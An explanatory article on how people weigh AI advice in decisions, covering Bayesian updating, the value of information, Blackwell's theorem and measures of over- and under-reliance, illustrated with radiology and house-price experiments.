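# Over-reliance on AI advice and the informational value of AI signals in human decisions

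## AI advice and the person who decides

AI advice is an estimate, label or recommendation that a computer system gives to a person, who then makes the decision. Doctors get advice about scans, lenders get it about applicants, and office workers ask chatbots for it. Researchers draw on economics, statistics, psychology and human-computer interaction to study how much this advice could improve decisions if people made the best possible use of it, and how much of that improvement they lose by using it badly. Bad use can even make decisions worse than they would be without the advice. The best-known mistake is over-reliance, which roughly means giving advice too much weight.

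Much of the evidence comes from radiology. For example, a radiologist might see on a chest X-ray an opacity, a patch in the lung that could be fluid, pus or blood. The most likely explanation is pus from pneumonia, and the persistent cough recorded in the treating doctor's notes supports this. Without the cough, cancer would become more likely. After the radiologist forms a view, her screen shows an AI's estimate of the probability that the patient has the condition, and she must decide whether to recommend follow-up.

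In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the experiment varied whether they also saw the clinical history, the AI's probabilities, both or neither. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image, so a cough mentioned in the clinical history could not affect its estimate.

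### The unknown fact and the signals

The right decision depends on whether the patient has the condition, which the radiologist does not know. Theorists call this fact the state and write it Y, with Y = 1 if the condition is present and Y = 0 if it is absent. Often nobody can observe Y directly. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the averaged judgement of five experienced chest specialists in place of Y. "Accuracy" in their results therefore means agreement with that panel.

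The radiologist can observe only signals. A signal is any observation that is statistically related to the unknown fact, meaning that it turns up more often, or takes different values, when the condition is present than when it is absent. The patch on the image and the cough are both signals, and so is the AI's estimate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses H for her own evidence, together with what her training and experience let her read in it, and A for the AI's estimate. Its model treats a machine's output in the same way as a laboratory result or a colleague's opinion. The definition does not require H and A to be separate pieces of evidence, and in the X-ray case they are not, since the radiologist and the classifier look at the same image.

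Her degree of belief before she sees a signal is her prior, and her degree of belief afterwards is her posterior. Both terms are relative to a particular signal, so what she believes after studying the X-ray is her posterior with respect to the X-ray and her prior with respect to the AI's estimate.

### Updating by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior. It is easiest to use with odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

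posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal if the condition is present, divided by the probability of seeing it if the condition is absent.

Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor working alone flags 70% of the patients who have it and mistakenly flags 1% of those who do not. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio of a flag is 70/1 = 70, so the odds after a flag are 70 to 999, a probability of about 6.5%. The probability is low because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones. Among 100,000 patients, the doctor flags 70 of the 100 who are sick and 999 of the 99,900 who are healthy, so only 70 of the 1,069 flagged patients have the disease.

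If an AI with the same error rates flags the same patient, and its errors are independent of the doctor's, the odds rise by another factor of 70, to 4,900 to 999, and the probability rises to 83.1%. Independence here means that among patients with the disease, the doctor's flag does not change the probability of the AI's flag, and that the same is true among patients without the disease. If the same shadows tend to mislead both the doctor and the AI, the AI's flag raises the odds by less than a factor of 70, possibly much less.

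Some decisions depend on a quantity, such as the width of a nodule. The quality of a signal about that quantity is usually measured by its precision, τ, which is the inverse of its variance (a measurement with a variance of 4 has a precision of 1/4). Cook (2026) explains in *Posterior variance* that, in the standard model with normal (bell-shaped) errors, every new data point raises the precision of the posterior, and the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the new data, weighted by their precisions.

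### Loss and the decision rule

The best decision depends on the probability of illness and on how bad each possible mistake would be, which the loss function, L, records. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, a correct decision has zero loss, a false positive (follow-up for a healthy patient) has one loss, and a false negative (a missed illness) has another. The radiologist minimizes her expected loss by recommending follow-up whenever the odds of illness exceed the loss from a false positive divided by the loss from a false negative. If a missed illness is four times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, the threshold is odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. In the example above, the probability of illness is below this threshold after one flag (6.5%) and well above it after two (83.1%).

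A decision rule assigns an action to everything the person might observe. "Follow up if both the AI and I flag the patient" is a decision rule, and so is "do whatever the AI recommends". We write a rule as a function δ(H, A) and, from here on, judge it by its expected loss, averaged over patients.

In the model, the radiologist acts on the probability she believes, but the loss depends on the probability that is correct given the evidence. If she believes the probability is 80% when the evidence supports 10%, she will order the follow-up, and it will be unnecessary in nine out of ten such cases.

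### Three arrangements

A hospital with such an AI can let the radiologist decide alone (using H), show her the AI's estimate and let her decide (using H and A), or let the AI decide alone (using A). Agarwal and colleagues study policies that choose among these arrangements case by case, based on the AI's estimate, and that take into account both errors and the radiologist's time.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three uses of AI in screening: serving as an independent reader in place of one of the two radiologists who would normally read each mammogram, sorting examinations by how much cancer they are likely to contain, and assisting a radiologist while she is still making up her mind. The last use is plainly advice, but sorting may also affect a radiologist's decisions. If her list contains more cancer than usual, she may, without noticing, change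 how readily she flags an abnormality.

The claim that AI "helps" can mean two things. It can mean that the person does better with the advice than without it, or that the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, which is called complementarity. Suppose a radiologist alone gets 20 cases in 100 wrong, the AI alone gets 10 wrong, and the radiologist with the AI's advice gets 15 wrong. A study that compares her results with and without the advice will report a success, but a hospital administrator could fairly ask why she still overrules the AI. One answer might be that someone has to be accountable for the diagnosis, but that is a different argument from accuracy. Both meanings are in use, and some of the disagreement over the mixed record of human-AI combinations comes from confusing them.

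AI advice does not help in either sense when a person decides worse with it than without it. Amin and colleagues call this impairment.

### Why impairment is puzzling

In principle, AI advice should not make people's decisions worse, because they can ignore it. A radiologist who finds the advice useless, for example, can disregard it and decide as she would have without it.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that for a decision-maker with coherent preferences, looking at free evidence before choosing never has a lower expected utility than choosing without it. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why a probability that rests on more evidence should be a better guide to action than one that rests on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's short proof and its forerunners, which include an unpublished note by Frank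 Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and a theorem in Leonard Savage's 1954 book.

The proof is roughly that someone who looks first can pick the best action for each result she might see, while someone who does not look must pick one action for all of them. The person who looks can also pick the same action for every result, so her best plan cannot be worse, and it is strictly better unless one action is best whatever she sees.

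In the disease example, the doctor flags 1,069 patients, and we assume that a missed illness costs 4 and an unnecessary follow-up costs 1. Without the AI, her best policy is to follow up on none of them, which misses 70 sick patients at a total cost of 280. If she also sees the AI's independent flags and follows up only when both agree, she misses 21 sick patients (cost 84) and follows up on about 10 healthy ones (cost 10), for a total of 94. Ignoring the AI would leave the cost at 280, so she could do worse than that only by acting on its advice wrongly.

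The guarantee holds on average, so even a perfect reasoner will sometimes follow a good signal into an error. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when a simulated AI's suggestion was wrong. The drop is large, but we would expect some drop on those cases from anyone who had good reason to trust the system. The drop alone does not show that the readers would have been better off without the AI.

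The results for the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues are harder to reconcile with correct updating. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, and a statistically ideal combination of its estimates with their own would have done better still, yet access to the AI did not improve their performance on average. When the AI's probability fell in the middle of the range, where it is least informative, they did worse with it than without it. Good's argument applies within each group of cases that share an AI estimate as well as overall, since the radiologists could have ignored the middling estimates and used the rest. Their worse performance in those cases therefore conflicts with correct updating, which Agarwal and colleagues reject as a description of their participants.

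### Where the explanation could lie

If the theorem and the finding are both correct, then one of the theorem's assumptions fails in practice. One assumption is that the person draws the right conclusion from what she sees, but she may give the AI's estimate too much or too little weight. She may also count shared evidence twice, by treating the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when she and the AI have read the same X-ray.

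Another assumption is that the radiologist's own evidence stays the same whether or not she receives the advice. If she sees a reassuring estimate, she may look less hard at the image or skip a further test. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) proves that when gathering information takes effort, this can lower the quality of the final decision even if she is fully rational. This does not contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that information is free, and Wheeler reports the standard view that supposed exceptions to the theorem always conceal a cost of learning. But the patient can still be harmed by a diagnosis missed because the radiologist saved effort. Over time the radiologist may also lose skill, so that her unaided judgement gets worse. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists this deskilling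 among the long-term risks of AI use in healthcare and elsewhere.

"Misuse" is the usual word for a person's failure to make the best use of advice. Here it means poor use of honest advice by somebody who is trying to get the decision right, whereas in discussions of AI policy it generally refers to malicious use, such as fraud or writing malware. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the older usage to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, in which "misuse" meant relying on automation too much and "disuse" meant relying on it too little. Amin and colleagues use "misuse" more broadly, for any departure from the best use of the signal, so a radiologist who rejects a good estimate misuses it, and so does one who accepts a bad one. The broader sense is more convenient, since both errors raise the expected loss and can be measured against the same ideal.

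## What AI advice is worth to someone who already knows something

Good's theorem shows that free advice cannot hurt a person who uses it perfectly. How much it can help depends on her decision and what she already knows, so the same AI can be very useful to one doctor and useless to another.

### The value of a signal

The value of a signal is the lowest expected loss a person can achieve without it, minus the lowest expected loss she can achieve with it. Amin and colleagues write this as

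v(S) = L₀ − min E[L(Y, δ(S))]

Here L₀ is the expected loss from the best single action for everybody, E is the average over patients, and the minimum is over all decision rules δ that can use the signal S. The value cannot be negative, because one of those rules ignores S.

In the rare disease example, a missed illness counts as a loss of 4 and an unnecessary follow-up as a loss of 1. With no information, the best plan is to follow up on nobody, which misses all 100 sick people in 100,000, for a total loss of 400. The doctor's flags have no value here because the probability of disease after a flag is 6.5%, still below the 20% threshold for following up.

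If a missed illness costs 100 instead, a follow-up is worthwhile when the chance of illness is above about 1%. Following up on every flagged patient then costs 3,999 (30 missed illnesses and 999 unnecessary follow-ups), while following up on nobody costs 10,000. The same flags are now worth the difference, 6,001. A signal has value only if at least one of its possible results would change what the person does.

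For two common loss functions, the value takes a familiar statistical form. Under squared loss, the person estimates a quantity and loses the square of her error. Her best estimate is the mean and her expected loss is the variance, so

v(S) = Var(Y) − Var(Y | S)

where the last term is the variance that remains, on average, after she sees S. If the widths of nodules vary between patients with a variance of 4, and a measurement has an error variance of 4, the precisions add up to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The remaining variance is 2, so the measurement is worth 2.

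Under log loss, the person states a probability d that the condition is present. She loses −log d if it is present and −log(1 − d) if it is absent, so she loses most when she is confident and wrong. The value of a signal is then I(Y; S), the mutual information between the signal and the fact, which is the average amount by which the signal reduces her uncertainty. By this measure, the doctor's flag has value even where it changes no follow-up decision, because any change in belief changes the stated probability, which is the action under log loss. In the rare-disease example, the flag removes about a third of the uncertainty.

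### What the advice adds

A doctor who consults an AI already has her own evidence, H. What matters to her is the marginal value of the AI's advice, A:

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

The value of AI advice to someone who already has a signal is the value of having both signals minus the value of having only her own, assuming she makes the best use of the information in each case.

Suppose the AI has the same error rates as the doctor. If a missed illness costs 4, the AI's flags alone are also worth nothing. But if its errors are independent of hers, a patient flagged by both has an 83.1% probability of being ill. Following up on only those patients then lowers the total cost from 400 to 214 (51 missed illnesses and about 10 unnecessary follow-ups). Because the doctor's flags alone save nothing, the marginal value of the AI's advice to her is the full reduction of 186.

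Now suppose that the AI's flag is a copy of the doctor's, perhaps because the developers trained it to predict what she would write and it does so perfectly. It still flags 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, so it would score the same on an accuracy test as before. But once the doctor has flagged a patient, the AI is certain to flag the same patient, sick or healthy. The likelihood ratio of its flag is therefore 1/1 = 1, so the odds stay at 70 to 999, the probability stays at 6.5%, and the marginal value is zero. Most real systems probably fall between these cases, because they share some of their evidence with the person they advise (this share is the overlap).

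The lowest total cost per 100,000 patients in each case is:

| Evidence available | A missed illness costs 4 | A missed illness costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 10,000 |
| One flag | 400 | 3,999 |
| Two independent flags | 214 | 2,888 |
| A flag and its copy | 400 | 3,999 |

### Complements and substitutes

When a missed illness costs 4, the AI's independent flag is worth 186 to the doctor but 0 to someone with no other evidence. Economists call signals complements when, as here, one is worth more to someone who already has the other. When a missed illness costs 100, the AI's flag is worth only 1,111 to the doctor but 6,001 to someone with no other evidence, which makes the signals substitutes. At that cost, one flag is enough to justify a follow-up, so the AI can help only by finding patients the doctor missed. It finds 21 such patients, which saves 2,100, but it also adds 989 unnecessary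 follow-ups.

The signals are complements when v(A, H) is greater than v(A) + v(H), and substitutes when it is smaller. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an extreme example of complements. Two people each see a different fair coin, and the unknown fact is whether the coins match. Either coin alone is worth nothing, because it leaves the probability of a match at one half. Together the coins reveal whether they match, which under squared loss is worth 1/4, all of the original variance.

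Theorists disagree about whether the labels should depend on the decision. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call two signals complements only if each makes the other more valuable in every decision problem, and substitutes only if each makes the other less valuable in every one. Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner object in *Informational Substitutes* (2017) that most pairs of signals can be either, depending on the decision. The two flags are such a pair, so under the stricter definition they are neither complements nor substitutes. Defining the labels for a particular decision is more useful to a hospital choosing an AI, since the hospital has particular decisions in mind and some idea of how serious its mistakes would be.

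### When one signal is better for every decision

Sometimes we can tell which of two AI signals is more valuable without knowing how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose one version of an AI displays a probability, and another displays only a flag whenever that probability exceeds 50%. A doctor who sees the probability can work out whether the flag would have appeared, so she can make any decision she could have based on the flag. The version with the probability is therefore at least as valuable to her.

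A signal Q is a garbling of a signal P if someone could produce Q by scrambling the result of P, possibly at random, without looking at the true state. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that a garbled signal is never more valuable than the original. This is because a person who has P can scramble it herself and follow the best rule for Q, so she can do at least as well as she could with Q alone, and she may do better by using P directly.

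The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if P is at least as valuable as Q in every decision problem, then Q must be a garbling of P. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for two possible states, such as sick and healthy. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with extending the result to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and gives a new proof without that restriction. Together, the two directions form Blackwell's theorem, which means that a more informative signal never hurts someone who uses it optimally, and that "more informative" has an exact meaning that does not depend on any particular decision.

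Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, gives a second way to see why the theorem holds. A more informative signal spreads a person's possible beliefs further apart while leaving their average unchanged. Suppose she can either follow up or not. The expected loss from each action is a straight line when plotted against the probability of illness, and she picks the action with the lower expected loss. If a signal moves her belief above the threshold where the lines cross in some cases and below it in others, she can switch actions and her average loss falls. If all her possible beliefs stay on the same side of the threshold, her average loss stays the same, as happened with the single flag when the loss from a missed illness was 4.

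The theorem depends on several assumptions. In Börgers's set-up, the person sees the result, chooses from a fixed set of actions and tries to minimize her expected loss. He also lets her choose between actions at random, because otherwise pure noise could seem useful just as a way to randomize. The loss depends only on her action and the true state, so getting the signal adds nothing to it, and neither does any blame for overruling a machine. Nobody else changes their behaviour because she has the information. To use the signal optimally, she also has to know how often each result occurs in each state, which few users of an AI know in any detail. Finally, like Good's theorem, this theorem takes the rest of her evidence as given.

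Many pairs of AI systems have no ranking in Blackwell's sense. One system might detect 70% of cases of an illness with 1% false positives, and another 95% with 10% false positives. Neither is a garbling of the other, so the better choice depends on how bad a missed illness is compared with an unnecessary follow-up.

### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually report how well an AI performs alone on a fixed set of test cases. Better scores on such a benchmark are evidence that v(A) has risen, as Amin and colleagues point out. But a person who uses the AI as an assistant benefits from v(A | H), which may not have risen if the AI only got better at things she already knew.

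If a person's own evidence is independent of the errors of two AIs, the AI that is more informative alone is also more informative when combined with that evidence, as Blackwell proved in 1951. Without independence, the ranking can reverse. For example, a weaker AI might detect only 60% of sick patients and flag 2% of healthy ones, but make errors that are independent of the doctor's. Used alone, the AI that copies the doctor's flags is at least as good for every possible decision, because the weaker AI's flags have the same quality as a garbled version of the copying AI's flags. But when a missed illness counts as a loss of 4, the copying AI is worth nothing to the doctor, so a hospital that bought it for its better benchmark score would get no benefit. If the weaker AI agrees with the doctor's flag, the probability of disease rises to 67.8%, and following up on the patients they both flag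 reduces the total loss by 148.

The same tool can also be worth much more to a novice than to an expert. Suppose an AI measures nodules with an error variance of 4, and a novice cannot measure them at all. For the novice, the AI reduces the variance from 4 to 2, so it is worth 2. An expert whose own measurement has an error variance of 1 has already reduced the variance from 4 to 0.8. If the AI's errors are independent of hers, it reduces this to about 0.67 and is worth about 0.13, one fifteenth of its value to the novice. If the AI makes the same errors as the expert because both rely on the same features of the image, it is worth even less. Amin and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI that mostly summarizes an X-ray may help non-experts while adding almost nothing for an expert who has already read it. This is an illustration that they do not test on real users.

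Novices do not always gain more from AI advice. In the rare-disease example where a missed illness counts as a loss of 4, a novice with no evidence of her own gains nothing from the AI's flag, because a 6.5% probability of illness does not justify a follow-up. The doctor gains 186, because the doctor's own flag brings the patient close enough to the threshold for the AI's flag to change the decision. Which of the two should have the tool depends on what each of them knows and on the decision they face, so a benchmark score cannot settle it.

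### Estimating the marginal value from data

Researchers measuring v(A | H) cannot observe everything that a radiologist saw and understood. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, use her decisions instead, reasoning that any information she used should show up in how her decisions vary. Their method needs past cases that record the person's decision, the AI's prediction and the true outcome. They train one statistical model to predict the outcome from the person's decisions alone, and another to predict it from her decisions and the AI's predictions together. For each case they find the best action according to each model, and they estimate what the AI could add as the average difference in payoff between the two actions.

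This quantity is close to v(A | H), but if the radiologist noticed a cough in the notes and did not use it, an AI that does use it gets credit for adding information. This may be the right way to count for somebody who wants to improve decisions, but a high estimate does not prove that the AI had evidence the person lacked. The estimate also depends on the statistical model. In a chest X-ray task, Guo and colleagues estimated that the images reduced squared error by 0.086 with linear regression and by 0.108 with gradient boosting, a more flexible method.

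That task used records from a Boston hospital to determine whether patients had heart dysfunction, with blood tests as the ground truth. Each of five AI models added information worth at least 20% of the total available beyond the radiologists' reports, and the reports also added information to every model. But the researchers had reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", so some of what the models appeared to add may have been in the full text. One model, VisionTransformer, came out slightly ahead and stayed ahead across a family of loss functions, which makes it the most informative of the five in Blackwell's sense. Choosing by standalone accuracy would probably have given the same result here, since all five models were trained on the same images.

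Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total available value, and the people's first judgements about 15%. Their judgements after seeing the predictions carried only about 30%. The advice contained a lot of information that people lacked, and they did not use most of it.

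Data from 1,088 people on four other tasks show a similar shortfall. With AI advice, people's squared error fell by 12% to 37% of the reduction that Guo and colleagues estimated was possible. Their figures only partly support their conclusion that these estimates predict which tasks people will improve on most. The estimated possible reduction was larger for a task based on census data than for a task about cities (0.115 against 0.092), yet people improved much less on the census task (0.014 against 0.034).

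Their most direct test was an experiment with 421 online participants, who each guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's estimate. The participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with rescaled values. One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that participants could understand. Alone, the two AIs were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but their estimated marginal values were 4.6 percentage points of error for the AI with all six features and 2.0 for the other.

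In practice the two AIs helped by similar amounts. Participants' average error fell by 6.2 percentage points with the six-feature AI and by 6.0 with the four-feature AI, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.555). Both improvements are larger than the estimated marginal values, which is possible because those estimates assume that people's first guesses are already used as well as they can be. If participants tended to price every house too high, for example, a statistician could have corrected that without any AI, while the participants may have needed the AI's estimate to do it.

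The six-feature AI helped participants more than the four-feature AI only when they also saw which features gave its estimate information that people's own guesses usually lacked. With these features highlighted, errors fell by 6.9 points with the six-feature AI and 5.3 with the four-feature one, a significant difference. With a standard explanation, which shows how far each feature raised or lowered the estimate, errors fell by 5.9 and 6.2 points, and with no explanation by 6.0 and 6.3. Both of these small differences favoured the four-feature AI, although it had less information to add.

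## What counts as over-reliance

Over-reliance is giving advice more weight than it deserves, given how reliable it is and how much it adds to what the person already knows. Under-reliance is giving it less. Researchers rarely know the ideal weight, so most experiments use a simpler test, which counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. This test can give the opposite result from the definition.

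### Reliance, trust and automation bias

The distinction between the two errors comes from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 description of the misuse and disuse of automation. Researchers now measure these errors with a method from psychology experiments on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, such experiments with an AI as the advisor surged around 2020. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), earlier research tried to make people follow advice as much as possible, and this aim changed partly because people were increasingly using AI advisors that make mistakes.

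*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. A doctor who is short of time may rely on an AI that she does not much trust. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust in an AI and more intention to rely on it followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425. Their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much they agreed with the advice, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

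Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it against other evidence, is only one possible cause of over-reliance. If a vendor tells a doctor that an AI is right 95% of the time and the true figure is 80%, she may weigh its advice sensibly given what she believes and still over-rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues also mention organisations that treat an AI as authoritative, and interfaces that make accepting its output effortless. Under-reliance has different causes, including algorithm aversion, in which people avoid a system after seeing it make mistakes.

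### Sorting decisions into four outcomes

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed the measure that many researchers now use. The participant records a decision, sees the AI's advice and then records a final decision. The researchers take the cases in which either the participant's first decision or the advice was right, but not both, and sort them by what she did next:

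| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain how two ratios summarise the results. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first decision and right advice in which the participant switched to the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first decision and wrong advice in which she kept her own answer. Ideally both equal 1. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

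The measure leaves out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. Suppose a radiologist answers a yes-or-no question about 100 scans. She is right in 60 and an AI is right in 80, and their errors are independent. Both are then right in 48 cases, only the AI in 32, only the radiologist in 12, and neither in 8. The four outcomes cover only the 44 cases in which they disagree. In the other 56, her final answer doesn't show whether the advice influenced her. In the 8 cases where both are wrong, the AI's agreement might persuade her to skip a test that would have exposed the mistake, and the measure would not record that effect.

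A study that doesn't record first decisions has a worse problem, because it can find over-reliance where there is none. If the radiologist never looks at the advice, she will still give the same wrong answer as the AI in 8 of the 20 cases where it is wrong. A researcher who sees only her final answers, and counts each match as an accepted error, will report that she over-relied on 40% of the wrong advice.

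The AI may influence even a recorded first decision. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, and noticed that repeated experience with the AI could change the answers people gave before seeing its advice on the next patient. With three diseases, the person and the AI can also give different wrong answers, such as cold and influenza for a patient with dengue, and the table has no row for this case.

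### An adviser that is right 80% of the time

Suppose the radiologist does look at the advice, but nothing in a scan or in either answer indicates who is right when she and the AI disagree. The AI is right in 32 of the 44 disagreements, or 73%, so she does best by following it every time. She will then get 80 cases right, compared with 60 on her own.

Under the four-outcome measure, this policy produces 12 cases of over-reliance and a relative self-reliance of zero, the worst possible score. The number of cases is 20 if researchers also count the wrong recommendations she already agreed with. If a training course then persuades her to reject the AI's answer in a random half of their disagreements, her cases of over-reliance fall from 12 to 6, but she now gets only 70 scans right.

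*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the usual test outcome-graded reliance, because it judges a decision by how it turned out. In the paper's example, an AI makes the same recommendation for two loan applications with identical details. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by this test the lender was right to follow the AI in one case and wrong in the other, although no one could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should follow the AI whenever she can expect it to do better than she would. By that standard, the radiologist who always follows the AI does nothing wrong.

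They also show that people can score perfectly on outcome-graded reliance and still get poor results. In one example, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time, Blake 50% and their AI 10%. The AI's explanations let both people recognise every case in which it is right, so they accept its answer in those cases and otherwise use their own. Both handle the advice almost flawlessly, yet Avery gets 82% right and Blake 55%. A reliance score therefore cannot replace a measure of how good the decisions are.

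The outcome-graded test works when people can check the advice. If an AI draws a path out of a maze, anyone can trace it, and a person who accepts a path that runs through a wall has made an avoidable mistake. Most of the tasks researchers study, such as predicting whether a defendant will be re-arrested, don't allow such a check.

Strategy-graded reliance does not specify what the person should have known. Fok and Weld list several possibilities. She might know only how often she and the AI have been right in the past, in which case she should always follow whichever has the better record. She might also know which situations cause trouble, as a photographer knows to override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Or she might know that the AI rarely raises a false alarm, and so accept its positive findings and examine only its negative ones. More of her decisions will look like mistakes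 if we assume she could have known more.

### Relying at the wrong rate and relying in the wrong cases

Before their house-price experiment, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned the idea of judging a strategy into a calculation in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They started from an apparent contradiction. In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow the advice more. Yet when researchers apply the usual test to the same data, most of the lost performance comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should follow it less.

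Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as how often she adopts the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They compare her with an ideal reasoner who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each is right in cases of that kind, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies on the AI if her reliance level is higher than the ideal reasoner's, and under-relies if it is lower. Because reliance is measured over many decisions, a single case of following a wrong AI answer does not show over-reliance.

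When nothing indicates whether the radiologist or the AI is right, the ideal reasoner always follows the AI. A radiologist who does the same makes as many correct decisions as the ideal reasoner. One who follows the AI only half the time under-relies on it and makes 10 fewer correct decisions.

Suppose instead that the scans do contain a clue to who is right. In 11 of the 44 disagreements the image is blurred, and the radiologist is right in 9 of those. In the other 33 the image is sharp, and the AI is right in 30. The ideal reasoner takes the radiologist's answer on blurred images and the AI's on sharp ones, which gives 48 + 9 + 30 = 87 correct decisions and a reliance level of 33/44, or 75%.

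A person can fall short of 87 by following the AI at the wrong rate or by following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues work out the best score that anyone could reach with her reliance level, if she chose perfectly which of the AI's answers to accept. The gap between the ideal score and this one is her reliance loss. The gap between this one and her actual score is her discrimination loss. In the example, counting losses in correct decisions per 100 scans:

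| When they disagree, she follows the AI | Correct decisions | Cases of over-reliance (four-outcome measure) | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| In a random half of cases | 70 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| In a random 75% of cases | 75 | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| Always | 80 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Only on sharp images | 87 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The radiologist with no cases of over-reliance makes the worst decisions, and even the ideal policy produces three such cases. Following the AI at the right rate, but choosing at random when to follow it, is worse than always following it. A warning that makes a radiologist follow the AI less will therefore do harm unless it also helps her recognise the cases in which the AI tends to fail.

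The two losses do not always indicate the right remedy. If the radiologist does not know that blurring matters, she can do no better than always follow the AI, yet the calculation counts her whole shortfall as reliance loss. Warning her against trusting the AI too much would be useless, because she needs help telling cases apart. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that measures against one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

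Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explaining the advice had not improved their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this was because it led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal reasoner would, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the gap between their performance and the ideal reasoner's came from accepting the AI's answers in the wrong cases.

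In another of the experiments, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that even an ideal reasoner would have gained little by adding the human answers to the AI's, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI outperforming the AI alone. In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted re-arrest. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss, but a slightly higher discrimination loss, than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start. The four-outcome measure requires people to make a decision before they see the AI's advice, so using it may change the behaviour researchers want to observe.

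The results depend on how well researchers can estimate what an ideal reasoner would know. When every case is different, they have no record of how often the AI was right in identical cases. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treat the outcomes in the data as if the ideal reasoner could have predicted them, which sets the standard too high. In the version of our example where nothing shows who is right, this method could credit the ideal reasoner with 92 correct decisions, when nobody could expect more than 80. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases, which sets the standard too low. Their framework also assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not cover a person who gets a house price estimate from an AI and settles on a figure between that and her own.

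### How studies differ

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten compared only the final decision with the advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third approach, based on whether the technology dominates the person for better or worse. When a person starts out wrong and switches to the AI's right answer, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, but under the third approach it is "beneficial over-reliance".

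Studies also calculate the rate of over-reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis divide the number of right answers that people abandoned for wrong advice by the number of initial disagreements. For the radiologist who always follows the AI, this is 12/44, or 27%. Dividing the same 12 cases by the number of cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong gives 100%. A reader comparing rates from two studies could easily mistake a difference in denominators for a difference in behaviour.

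Thirteen of the 22 studies reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. A study that reports only one of these cannot show whether people have become better at judging advice or just more or less willing to take it. Twenty studies recruited people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Twenty recorded participants' first decisions in at least part of the study.

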